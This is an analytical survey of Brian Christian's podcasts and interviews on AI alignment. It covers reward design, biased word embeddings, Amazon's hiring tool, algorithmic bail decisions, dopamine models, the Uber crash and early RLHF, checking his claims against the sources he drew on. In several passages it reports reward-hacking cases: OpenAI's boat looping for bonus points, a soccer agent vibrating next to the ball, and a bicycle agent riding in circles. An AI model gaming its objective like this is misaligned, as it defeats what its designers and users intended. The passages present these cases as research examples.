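# Brian Christian's interviews and talks on AI alignment and language models

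## Who Brian Christian is and where he has spoken about alignment

Brian Christian is an American author and computer scientist best known for *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book about getting AI systems to do what people want, which may differ from what they literally specified. He held visiting posts at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote it. He then became an alignment researcher, earning a doctorate at Oxford between 2023 and 2026, and now holds a research fellowship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). Since the book came out, he has also explained alignment to people outside the field in podcasts, radio interviews, lectures and written interviews.

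Christian studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University, then took a master's in poetry at the University of Washington. He was Director of Technology for the literary publisher McSweeney's from 2013 to 2022, according to his *Bio / Contact* page. His first book, *The Most Human Human* (2011), came out of serving as a human "confederate" in a Turing test, in which judges chat by text with a person and a program and try to tell which is which. *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), written with Tom Griffiths, applies ideas from computer science to everyday decisions. *The Alignment Problem* is partly a history, and Christian told Wood (2024) in *Brian Christian*, an interview for Oxford's alumni site, that he traced the field's open problems through the stories of about a hundred researchers.

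The *Research* page of Christian's website dates his first Berkeley post to 2007, when he was a research assistant in a computational cognitive science lab, so his later move into research was less sudden than it may look. His Oxford thesis is titled *What Humans Want: Models of Preference, Choice, and Reward in Minds and Machines*. The dates of his interviews matter because in February 2022, on Tech Refactored, a podcast from the Nebraska Governance and Technology Center, he was talking about other people's research, while by April 2024 he was describing studies he meant to run himself.

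### Machine learning in brief

Christian usually starts his explanations by contrasting two ways of making software. In the older way, a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples or feedback, and the software learns its behaviour from them. The host of Tech Refactored illustrated this with a spreadsheet. Typing in a formula that adds column A to column B tells the computer what to do. A learning system gets only the filled-in columns and has to work out that column C is the sum of A and B, though it may find a different rule that also fits the data.

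Christian replied that the user was probably hoping for addition, but that in other cases it is not even clear at first what the system has learned. For example, a person might stack some blocks for a robot to copy, and the next set of blocks might be positioned slightly differently. The single demonstration would be consistent with repeating the same arm movements, putting the block at the same spot in the room, or putting it at the same spot relative to the other block.

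Engineers call the examples training data, and Christian used the video game Super Mario Bros. to explain what can go wrong with them. A system that has practised only on the first level may in effect memorise the button presses. If someone then moves a pipe or adds an enemy, the memorised jumps no longer work. Researchers call this overfitting. They can shuffle the pipes and enemies during training so that the system has to find strategies that "generalise", or work on new layouts. But those strategies may fail on an underwater level, where the physics is different. Christian said researchers worry a great deal about whether a system will stay within the range of situations it trained on once people put it to use.

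Learning also needs an objective, which is the quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible, such as the share of photographs a system labels wrongly or the points it scores in a game. TDS's *85. Brian Christian* (2021), an episode of the Towards Data Science podcast, introduces him with a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI trained a system to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The system found that it could collect practically unlimited bonus points by looping around a series of targets, ramming obstacles and at times travelling the wrong way, and it did that instead of completing the circuit as fast as it could. The system had not malfunctioned, because its objective was the score and looping increased it.

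The boat was a case of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose sequences of actions that earn the most reward. A reward is a number, positive or negative. Christian spoke of the carrot and the stick in *AI Alignment with Brian Christian of 'The Alignment Problem'*, an episode of the Silicon Valley business podcast The Closed Session. If the system takes *T* actions and receives rewards *r*₁ to *r*_T, it tries to make the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T as large as possible. It doesn't try to make each term large, so a chess move that gives up a piece can still be the right one. In chess every term but the last may be zero. After a lost game, the system has a single bad result and dozens of moves that might have caused it. Researchers use the term credit assignment for working out which moves helped and which hurt.

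Christian linked this to the animal experiments of psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, whose rats had to find out which lever brought food. He also distinguished two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based system works out ahead of time what its actions will lead to, while a model-free system has only something like habits. He thought most human behaviour, from keeping one's balance to reaching for a snack, was closer to the model-free kind.

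### His definition, and Wiener's warning

Christian's wording varies when he defines the alignment problem. On Tech Refactored in 2022, he framed it as a question about learning: "do these systems really learn the things we think they're learning", and will they do what we want? On The Closed Session in July 2023, he described a common failure in which a trained system does "the thing that we specified", which turns out not to be what we wanted. In 2024, he told Wood that the problem is how to get machines to behave "in accordance with human norms and human values". He then asked, much as he had in 2022, how we can be sure that systems learn the right things from the right examples.

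The first two versions measure a system against the intentions of the people who build or use it, while the later one measures it against norms and values. A debt-collection program that harasses people exactly as its owner hoped would meet only the first standard. It would be rash to infer a change of mind from a few sentences meant for different audiences, particularly as *Brian Christian*, his speakers' agency Leigh Bureau's page advertising his standing lecture on alignment, also includes human values and societal norms in its definition. But the later wording raises the question of whose norms apply, which the earlier versions can avoid.

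Christian traces the idea to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener's 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warns that if we pursue our purposes with a machine that we cannot interfere with once it is running, we had better be quite certain that the purpose we put into it is "the thing that we truly desire". Christian quoted this warning on Tech Refactored. The following year, on The Closed Session, he paraphrased Wiener from memory as saying that putting the wrong purpose into a system means "setting ourselves up for disaster", and added that machine learning systems of Wiener's day could barely play checkers.

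Wiener's warning is as much about losing control of a machine as about choosing its goals badly, but the paraphrase keeps only the part about goals. It leaves out the other half of his condition, that nobody can interfere with the machine. If people can still step in, a wrong purpose may be no more than a nuisance, as it was with the boat, which OpenAI could switch off.

Wiener's warning is also slightly broader than Christian's use of it. Christian calls alignment an idea specific to machine learning, but the warning also applies to programs written by hand, which can pursue the wrong purpose too. In machine learning, nobody has written the behaviour down, so nobody can check it by reading the code. That seems to be why Christian puts the question about what systems have really learned right next to the quotation.

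### The book tour of 2021

Wiener already came up in the podcasts that Christian recorded for the book. The first was NVIDIA AI Podcast's *Making Machines More Human*, on 1 February 2021. In the description, the producers mention biased data and data sets used out of context as causes of misalignment. Two much longer conversations followed on 17 and 18 February, and the hosts of both published time-stamped notes with a link to Wiener's article.

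Kensy Cooperrider, the host of Many Minds, timestamped the references for the 2021 episode *Aligning AI with our values*, so readers can follow the order of the conversation. Wiener came up after seven minutes, followed by the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. Christian and Cooperrider then discussed failures of systems already in use, including Google's automatic photo tagging, which had gone badly wrong, and COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, in which ProPublica journalists had found bias. They also discussed the racial bias that manufacturers built into photographic film in the twentieth century, and the driverless car that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

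At 37 minutes the subject turned to psychology and Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", which says that animals tend to repeat what has brought them satisfaction. Christian then discussed a well-known 2015 paper in *Nature* on a system that beat human players at a number of Atari games but scored no points at *Montezuma's Revenge*. He also covered the link between dopamine in the brain and temporal-difference learning, a method in which a system corrects each prediction of reward using the next one.

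They talked for an hour before reaching two proposals for AI much more capable than today's. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is the idea that such an AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In "iterated distillation and amplification", people use many copies of a weaker system to train a stronger one, and then repeat the step. Judging roughly by the time stamps, they spent at most ten minutes on these proposals, compared with more than twenty on the failures of existing systems and more than twenty on learning in animals and machines.

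*BI 098 Brian Christian* (2021), an episode of the neuroscience and AI podcast Brain Inspired, had a different balance of topics. In the episode notes, the host lists methods for finding out what a neural network represents internally, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and infers what reward they are pursuing so that it can help them get it. But people may be wrong about their own values, and the machine might then go wrong too. Christian and the host discussed this problem for about nine minutes, and it is close to the subject of the thesis Christian began two years later.

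On 12 May, Christian gave a lecture listed as University of Vermont's *The Alignment Problem* (2021). According to the abstract, it would survey a field in which questions of ethics and safety had moved from the margins to arguably the centre within five years. On 3 June he spoke at Stanford HAI's *Reboot* (2021), an evening event in a series for people who work in technology and read books about it. The next day, the *New York Times* released his episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*, the largest platform of the tour. According to CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show*, he and Klein discussed how governments and corporations use machine learning, how to regulate algorithms, and how AI reflects inequality in society.

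### After ChatGPT, and what survives

Christian was still answering questions about the book in March 2022, at a session for Berkeley students that CHAI recorded in its *UC Berkeley AI Value Alignment Speaker Series*. At the end of November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and interviewers began to ask him about the news instead. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Artificial Intelligence made big leaps in 2022* (2022), the transcript of an NPR interview from 29 December, he called 2022 the year that AI research "went mainstream". He said that plagiarism, misinformation and toxic speech had been hypothetical problems in the academic literature, and that people now had to deal with them in real time. When the host, Ari Shapiro, asked where he stood between excited and terrified, Christian said he was very much both.

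In that interview, he also predicted systems that would combine language with vision and movement. He thought assistants that could see a user's screen, navigate a website and buy an airline ticket would arrive sooner than robots that fold laundry. Several companies have since released such assistants.

The *New York Times* reporter Brian X. Chen later interviewed him about ChatGPT (CHAI, *How to Use ChatGPT and Still Be a Good Person*, 2023). Christian spoke on New Zealand radio in RNZ's *Brian Christian* (2023) the week that Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In April 2024 he gave two written interviews, one to Wood and one to the US National Academies (Hamilton, *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, 2024). That month he also appeared with Sarah Lawrence College's president at the college's *In Conversation* (2024).

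In 2025 Christian recorded a short oral-history episode, SHIFT's *The Alignment Problem* (2025). That October he visited Bowdoin College in Maine, which had chosen his book for the whole community to read. The visit included a faculty workshop on language models, bias and higher education, followed by an evening event, Bowdoin's *The Alignment Problem with Brian Christian* (2025).

Apart from his episodes of the 80,000 Hours podcast, these are the main appearances on record from 2021 on:

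| Date | Programme or event | Form | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Feb 2021 | NVIDIA AI Podcast | podcast, 35 min | audio, description |
| 17 Feb 2021 | Many Minds | podcast, 83 min | audio, timed notes, link to a transcript |
| 18 Feb 2021 | Brain Inspired | podcast, 93 min | audio, timed notes |
| 12 May 2021 | University of Vermont | lecture | abstract |
| 26 May 2021 | TDS | podcast, 66 min | audio, notes |
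| 3 June 2021 | Stanford HAI | public event | listing |
| 4 June 2021 | *The Ezra Klein Show* | podcast | audio, notice by CHAI |
| 2021 | Linux Foundation member summit | talk | speaker listing |
| Feb 2022 | Tech Refactored | podcast | full transcript |
| 1 Mar 2022 | Berkeley speaker series | student Q&A | notice by CHAI |
| 29 Dec 2022 | NPR, on Hawaiʻi Public Radio | radio | full transcript |
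| Jan 2023 | *New York Times* | press interview | article, notice by CHAI |
| 1 Apr 2023 | RNZ | radio | audio, summary |
| 25 July 2023 | The Closed Session | podcast, 34 min | full transcript |
| 1 Apr 2024 | National Academies, by Hamilton | written interview | full text |
| 10 Apr 2024 | University of Oxford, by Wood | written interview | full text |
| 17 Apr 2024 | Sarah Lawrence College | public conversation | listing |
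| 19 Feb 2025 | SHIFT | podcast, 19 min | audio, notes |
| 6 Oct 2025 | Bowdoin | public event and workshop | notice |

Six of these have a complete text, counting the transcript linked from the Many Minds show notes. The NPR one is only a few minutes long, which leaves five substantial texts, from February 2021 to April 2024, for comparing his exact words. Show notes are weaker evidence because the hosts or producers usually write them. They establish that a subject came up, but the phrasing may not be Christian's. For example, we can tell from the notes that he talked about inverse reinforcement learning in February 2021, but not whether he expected it to work.

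## The 2022 Tech Refactored interview: biased data, uniform decisions and curiosity

The transcript of the February 2022 episode of Tech Refactored is the last long text from before ChatGPT's release in which Christian explains alignment. The host was Gus Hurwitz (spelled "Herwitz" in the transcript), director of the Nebraska centre that produced the podcast. Christian quoted Wiener's warning, then repeated a claim from the abstract of his 2021 Vermont lecture, that alignment had quickly moved from the fringes of AI to arguably its central question.

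As evidence, he cited facial recognition whose error rates vary widely with gender and skin colour, cars that hit people because they fail to recognise someone crossing the street, and risk scores that courts use for detention and parole. He later added a hiring tool. Chatbots do not come up. These examples make a good case that systems already in use were failing people. They are weaker evidence about the field, since they don't show how many AI researchers were working on the problem.

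### Word embeddings

Several of these systems learned from records of what people had written or decided. Christian's main example was the word embedding, which represents words as points in space and places words that people use in similar contexts close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, though he suggested picturing three. Because each point is a list of numbers, a program can also add and subtract words. For example, "swim" minus "swam" plus "ran" gives "run", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a point near "queen".

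Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding with 300 dimensions, built from Google News articles. They write the royal example as a match between two differences:

man − woman ≈ king − queen

Rearranged, this gives queen ≈ king − man + woman. The program works out the right-hand side and looks for the word whose direction from the origin is closest to that of the result. Christian said that such embeddings had gone from research papers to Google's search and translation products within a few years. A search engine can use them to find relevant pages that contain none of the words in the query.

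He then said that researchers in Boston had tried "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" and got a result close to "nurse". He evidently meant Bolukbasi and colleagues, who worked at Boston University and Microsoft's New England laboratory. Their own example is that father is to doctor as mother is to nurse.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran Christian's exact sum on the Google News embedding and got "gynecologist", not "nurse". They did get "nurse" when they replaced "man" and "woman" with "he" and "she". They also found a more serious problem. The usual programs exclude the words in the sum from the possible answers, so "doctor", arguably the unbiased answer, was never available. When they removed this restriction, the standard method returned "doctor" for both versions of the sum.

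The answer "queen" depends on the same restriction. Without it, the standard method's accuracy on a general test of analogies fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because it returned a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Subtracting "man" and adding "woman" seems to move the point only a little, so the nearest word is often the one it started from. Getting "doctor" back is therefore poor evidence that an embedding is free of bias.

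"Gynecologist" is hard to interpret too, because the woman in the analogy could be the doctor or the patient. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "woman" with "dog", without the restriction, they got "veterinarian".

They object to analogies as a test, but agree that embeddings contain human biases. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found bias without using analogies. They placed occupations along the line between "he" and "she", and found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the "she" end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end.

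Christian also had better evidence than the doctor example. He said that embeddings correlate closely with the Implicit Association Test, which measures associations that people may not report, and with official figures on which jobs men and women do. He also recalled a study, which he thought was from Stanford, that compared embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century and found that stereotypes of Asian Americans had changed dramatically. He wanted to use the same method to find out whether the news had become more sexist between 2021 and 2022. The bias in an embedding is what this kind of research measures, but it does harm when a company uses the embedding to choose people.

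### Amazon's résumé filter

Christian's example of such harm was a tool that Amazon built to rank job applicants. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the company began the work in 2014. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to particular words, but could not rule out that they would use other stand-ins for gender.

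Christian's retelling is close to this, with two differences. He described the tool as a word-embedding model, while Dastin mentions only models that recognised some 50,000 terms. Christian also said that the team gave up because it could not confidently remove the bias. According to Dastin's sources, the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. They said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Christian warned that women's applications could disappear without anyone knowing why, which might have happened if the tool had worked well enough to keep.

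Hurwitz asked whether it was fair to blame the algorithm for patterns it had found in us. Christian replied that machine learning inherently treats the future as a continuation of the past. A model trained on a company's hiring during the dot-com boom would continue the same patterns, whereas each generation of people tends to find its parents' morals archaic. He borrowed a comparison from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Banks still run 1970s programs in languages that hardly anyone can write now, and a model trained on ten-year-old data might likewise still be making decisions in fifty years.

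This is true of a model that copies old decisions and that nobody updates, but designers have other options. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, argue that a model can mirror past discrimination or undo it, depending on how people build it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), who review the case against uniform algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe a study that used a large company's interview and hiring data to compare ways of choosing candidates. One algorithm also learned from past data, but gave extra credit to candidates about whom that data revealed little. It picked a more diverse group than algorithms that ranked everyone by estimated quality.

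### One algorithm in place of many judges

Hurwitz then asked whether the problem was really scale, with a single algorithm doing a job for everybody. Christian compared this to monoculture in biology, where a single disease can wipe out a species with too little genetic variety. Most computers run one of three operating systems and most phones one of two, so a single flaw can expose two billion devices overnight. He worried about a similar monoculture of decisions, and gave pretrial detention as an example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and some judges are much stricter than others. This is unfair to defendants who get a strict judge, but the differences between judges also produce evidence about whether the strict ones are right.

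Suppose that Judge Smith and Judge Jones each get 100 defendants, assigned at random:

| | Smith | Jones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Released before trial | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Rearrested after release | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Random assignment makes the two groups roughly alike. If Jones releases everyone Smith would release, plus 20 more, then those 20 account for the 3 extra rearrests. So Smith is jailing about 17 people who would not have been rearrested to prevent 3 rearrests. People can disagree about whether that is worth it, but they know the tradeoff. If an algorithm exactly as strict as Smith decided all 200 cases instead, it would release 120 people, of whom 12 would be rearrested, and nobody would learn whether the other 80 would have been.

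Christian described a single defendant whom Smith would have jailed and Jones released. Usually nobody can know that about an individual, so the comparison works only for groups. It also fails if Smith would have freed some people whom Jones jails, because the 3 extra rearrests are then a net figure that we can't attribute to a particular 20 people.

Researchers do rely on such differences. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the most lenient fifth of judges in New York City had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the city's nearly random assignment of judges to study the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants. They attribute 4.2 percentage points of the 6.8-point gap to discrimination, meaning that judges released white and Black defendants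 with the same potential for misconduct at different rates.

The differences between judges also help researchers test algorithms. Researchers can start with the people a lenient judge released, let an algorithm choose which of them to detain until it matches a stricter judge's detention rate, and compare the remaining crime with that under the stricter judge. Ludwig and Mullainathan say such tests show algorithms predicting risk much more accurately than judges do. A court that handed every decision to one algorithm would lose this way of checking it.

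American courts have not gone that far, because judges still make the decisions and use the tools only for advice. But that advice is already quite uniform. Ludwig and Mullainathan count more than 66 million people in the places that use one tool, the Public Safety Assessment. They also correct Christian's description of courts' risk scores as machine learning. COMPAS, the best known of them, is based largely on human judgement about what should count. Christian's argument still holds, because mistakes in a single checklist that every judge had to obey would be just as hard to see.

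Hedden and Raghavan are sceptical of most complaints about monoculture, but think a version of this one is perhaps the most compelling. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown payoffs. Each person took the option with the better average so far and learned nothing about the other. When everyone shared the same information, they might all abandon a good option after an unlucky start, so the results were more likely to point to the wrong option than when separate groups learned independently.

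They propose making the single algorithm explore, or combining many different algorithms into one. They add that some exploration happens anyway in hiring, because firms cannot all hire the same person and some have to go further down the list. They leave criminal justice to future work. Courts have no set number of releases to fill, so they probably wouldn't be forced to explore in this way. A court could release a few borderline defendants at random to see what happens. Chance already affects who is released when a system randomly assigns defendants to strict and lenient judges, so this may be less outrageous than it sounds.

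### A separate model for each judge

Christian described a favourite paper, which he didn't name, whose author assumes that each judge has a personal way of weighing public safety against other things, such as a family's loss of income. He suggested a different remedy, which was to give each judge a model of his or her own decisions instead of using one system for the whole country. The model would apply that judge's values more consistently and wouldn't be affected by low blood sugar. This would also avoid averaging people's conflicting preferences, a problem he returned to in 2023.

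Judges do sentence inconsistently. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. A model could exclude football results. As long as the models differed and courts kept assigning cases at random, researchers could still compare strict decisions with lenient ones.

But a judge's consistent habits include prejudices. Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate is that 87% of New York's bail judges discriminate against Black defendants. A model that copied one of those judges would probably learn to discriminate too, and would do so every day. Removing race from the data might not help, because criminal history and type of charge can stand in for race, much as women's colleges stood in for gender at Amazon.

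It is also hard to infer a judge's values from decisions alone. A judge who detains many young men may care unusually strongly about public safety, or may overestimate how dangerous young men are. The decisions could look identical, and a model trained only on them would copy the error along with the value. Such errors are common. In a New Jersey study that Ludwig and Mullainathan describe, judges' predictions about 960 defendants had a correlation of only about 0.2 with who reoffended over the next twenty years. It would be safer to ask judges how they weigh the possible outcomes, and to estimate the risks separately from data.

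Bail is also an awkward fit for the proposal. According to Arnold and colleagues, the only legal aim of New York's bail judges is to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct before trial. That leaves little room for the personal values that Christian wanted to preserve. Sentencing would suit his proposal better, since sentencing judges may properly consider remorse, blame and a defendant's circumstances. Even then, someone would have to keep retraining the models. Otherwise they would tie each judge to old opinions, which is Christian's own complaint about machine learning.

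### The neuron and the dopamine signal

Hurwitz asked whether any of this was really intelligence. Christian thought that AI was "onto something", and gave two reasons.

One was the age of the basic idea. In the early 1940s the neurologist Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a teenage prodigy in logic, made a simple mathematical model of a nerve cell. The model cell multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and sends out a pulse if the total passes a threshold. Christian said the success of deep learning from about 2011 vindicated the first idea anyone had, once there was enough data and computing power.

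He left out that the 1940s model came without a practical method for finding the weights. Researchers worked out how to train large networks over the following decades, but it is far from clear that brains learn in the same way. The history suggests that networks of very simple units can do a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that they work the way brains do.

Christian's other reason was the link between dopamine and temporal-difference learning. Let *V*(*s*) be the total future reward that the system predicts in situation *s*. It moves to situation *s*′ and receives reward *r*. Its prediction error is

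*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system then adds a fraction of *δ* to *V*(*s*), so that its next prediction from there is better.

Suppose a light comes on and an animal then gets juice worth 1, and let *γ* be 1. At first the animal predicts nothing from the light, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After many repetitions, the animal predicts 1 when it sees the light. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the light, which the animal can't predict, produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that dopamine neurons follow this pattern. They fire at the juice early on and at the light later, and their firing dips when the juice doesn't arrive.

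Christian said that neuroscientists had been puzzled by a signal that was related to reward but wasn't reward itself, and that AI researchers recognised it from their work on backgammon. He said this was still the accepted explanation. That was a fair description in February 2022, but a serious rival theory, ANCCR, appeared later that year. It holds that an animal that receives a reward looks back for what might have caused it, and that dopamine carries "a causal association signal rather than a prediction error", as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* puts it.

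Much of the dispute is about timing. In ANCCR, an animal learns more from each reward when rewards are further apart, and the experiments in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* support such a link. Dopamine sometimes climbs gradually before a reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found that this climb depended on the time between trials, not on the delay between cue and reward. A temporal-difference model can reproduce this if *γ* changes with the time between trials, but the researchers knew of no principle by which it should.

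However, Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards and found that rewards without a cue weakened a learned association more than rewards with one. They took this to favour forward-looking prediction over ANCCR. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a paper by supporters of ANCCR, replies that the animals may have been treating the different cues as one. The dispute is unresolved, so "accepted" is now too strong. Even a perfect match would show only that brains and machines share one way of learning from reward, not that AI has found the principles of intelligence.

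### Montezuma's Revenge

Hurwitz's last topic was the trade-off between exploring and using what one already knows, which also applied to the judges discussed earlier. Christian's example was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that DeepMind's 2015 system had failed at. The player guides an explorer named Panama Joe through a temple full of traps, collecting keys that open other rooms. Christian overstated the system's abilities when he said it could play almost every Atari game at a superhuman level. DeepMind tested it on 49 games, and it reached more than three-quarters of a professional player's score in 29 of them.

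The difficulty is what researchers call sparse rewards. A reinforcement learning system starts by pressing buttons at random, then does more of whatever scores points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, almost every random move kills Panama Joe long before he reaches the first key. If reaching it took twenty correct choices in a row from four options each, random play would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Until then, the system would have no sign that any move was better than another.

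People don't need the points. Christian said that we play to find out what is behind the locked door, and that researchers made progress by giving their systems a similar drive. One simple way is to add a bonus for unfamiliar situations:

reward = points + *β* / √*N*(*s*)

Here *N*(*s*) is the number of times the system has been in situation *s*, and *β* sets the size of the novelty bonus. The first visit to a room earns the full bonus, and the hundredth earns a tenth of it. The bonus rewards the system for crossing the bridge even if there are no points on the other side.

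According to Christian, AI researchers took their formal model of this drive directly from psychologists who study how infants explore, and systems given this drive finally beat the game. He considered this a triumph for interdisciplinary work, which fits his later remark that AI contains a placeholder where cognitive science should go. The model could also have come from statisticians, who had been working on rules that favour uncertain options since at least 1985, in work that Hedden and Raghavan cite. The hiring algorithm that picked a more diverse group used a rule of this type.

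A novelty bonus is also an objective that can go wrong. Yuri Burda and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a system that earned reward for whatever it failed to predict. They put a television in its maze, and the system got held up in front of it because the random pictures never became predictable.

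## The 2023 Closed Session interview: how chatbots learn preferences, and whose

After ChatGPT's release, journalists wanted Christian to explain what was happening. He told Chen of the *New York Times* in December 2022 that we were "at the beginning of a broader societal transformation", and he appeared on RNZ in April 2023. He gave his fullest account of how chatbots work on The Closed Session on 25 July 2023. A couple of months earlier, he had given a keynote at a conference run by its hosts, Tom Chavez and Vivek Vaidya.

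Christian said that alignment had gone in a very short time from a thought experiment, to whiteboards at Berkeley and Stanford, to "applied engineering work" at companies such as OpenAI. This is true of the methods he went on to describe, which OpenAI was using in its products. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind much of what he said, acknowledges that working on current models doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

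### The soccer player that vibrated

Chavez asked for examples, and Christian gave a comic one and a tragic one. The comic one was about Astro Teller, who now runs Google X, and a program for the robot soccer competition RoboCup. A system that starts with random play may never score, the same problem that *Montezuma's Revenge* posed. The usual remedy is a shaping reward, a small extra reward for steps that seem to lead towards the real objective. In Christian's telling, Teller gave the system about a hundredth of the value of a goal each time it took possession of the ball. It learned to approach the ball and vibrate indefinitely, taking possession about 50 times a second.

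At that rate the player earns 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 goals' worth of reward every second, or 300 in a ten-minute match. A team that plays properly and wins 5–0 gets 5, plus a little for possession, which the vibrating player passes in just over ten seconds.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe. They give each situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising it is, and reward the system only for the change when it moves to situation *s*′:

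*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Let the potential Φ be 0.01 when the player has the ball and 0 when it doesn't, and let *γ* be 1. Winning the ball adds 0.01 to the reward and losing it subtracts 0.01, so winning and losing it fifty times adds nothing. Over a whole match, everything cancels except the potential at the start and at the end, so shaping adds at most 0.01 however the player behaves. The best strategy is the same as without shaping, but the player still gets an early hint that the ball matters. Ng and colleagues also showed that other added rewards don't guarantee this unless one knows more about the task.

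Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* quote a 1998 experiment with the same mistake. Researchers rewarded a system for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. A potential would have penalised it for the return half of each circle. But potentials protect only the original objective, so they would not have helped with OpenAI's boat, where points were the wrong thing to maximise.

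Some details of Christian's story look wrong. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, describe the team they entered in RoboCup in 1998. Teller was then at Carnegie Mellon, not Stanford, and the pair used genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining and mutating earlier ones. They did think that learning from goals alone was hopeless, and in a longer version of the paper they called it "a needle in a haystack search problem". So they gave credit for kicking the ball, but a player could gain at most a hundredth of a point from it in a whole game, and a goal outweighed all such credits combined. Neither version mentions a player vibrating. Parr (2024), in a set of lecture slides called *Shaping*, does include a soccer agent that "vibrates", but doesn't name Teller. Perhaps this happened in an earlier attempt, and Andre and Teller capped the credit for kicking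 because of it.

### The Uber crash

Christian's tragic example was the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. He thought the car was misaligned in two ways. He said the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had heavily implied that the training pictures included no jaywalkers. He also said that the system, built to put each object in the right category, couldn't choose between "pedestrian" and "bicyclist", though either would have been reason enough to avoid her. As a result, it never gave a clear answer to the software that plans the car's movements.

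The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) mostly supports the point about categories. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian. The switching was so dangerous because engineers had written the software to ignore its record of where she had been whenever the label changed. It therefore could not work out that she was crossing, and treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. The fault was more in the code around the classifier than in the classifier's objective.

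The claim about pictures has less support. Christian may have been thinking of the investigation's statement, quoted by the public broadcaster WHRO (2019), that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But the NTSB describes a different rule, under which the software assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. A lack of jaywalkers in the training data might explain why it never did, but that is an inference.

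Christian also left out most of the causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had turned off Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber's software also did not brake for one second after detecting an emergency, because the company was worried about false alarms.

Christian said that a person who couldn't tell what was ahead would slow down because of it, and that researchers were trying to build systems that do the same. Judging by the NTSB's figures, this could have saved Herzberg. At 2.7 seconds before impact, the software had already changed its label for her several times, and the car was about 50 metres away, doing 45 mph. If it had braked as hard as Uber's software allowed, it would have stopped in about 42 metres. But a car that brakes hard for everything it can't identify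 would also brake for plastic bags and risk being hit from behind, so someone has to decide how strongly it should respond to uncertainty.

### From predicting text to predicting preferences

Vaidya then asked about language models. Christian started with pretraining, "the PT of GPT", in which a system learns to predict the next word from a huge amount of text. Many tasks fit this form. For example, if an English paragraph ends by saying that a French translation follows, the most likely continuation is a translation. But the internet is full of horrible things, and a system that predicts them well will also write them. Ouyang and colleagues similarly say that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

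The "gold standard" for dealing with this, Christian said, was RLHF, though he added "as of this conversation" and returned to how well it works in 2024. He described three steps:

1. Contract workers look at pairs of answers and say which they like better.
2. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The company retrains the language model to write answers that get high scores.

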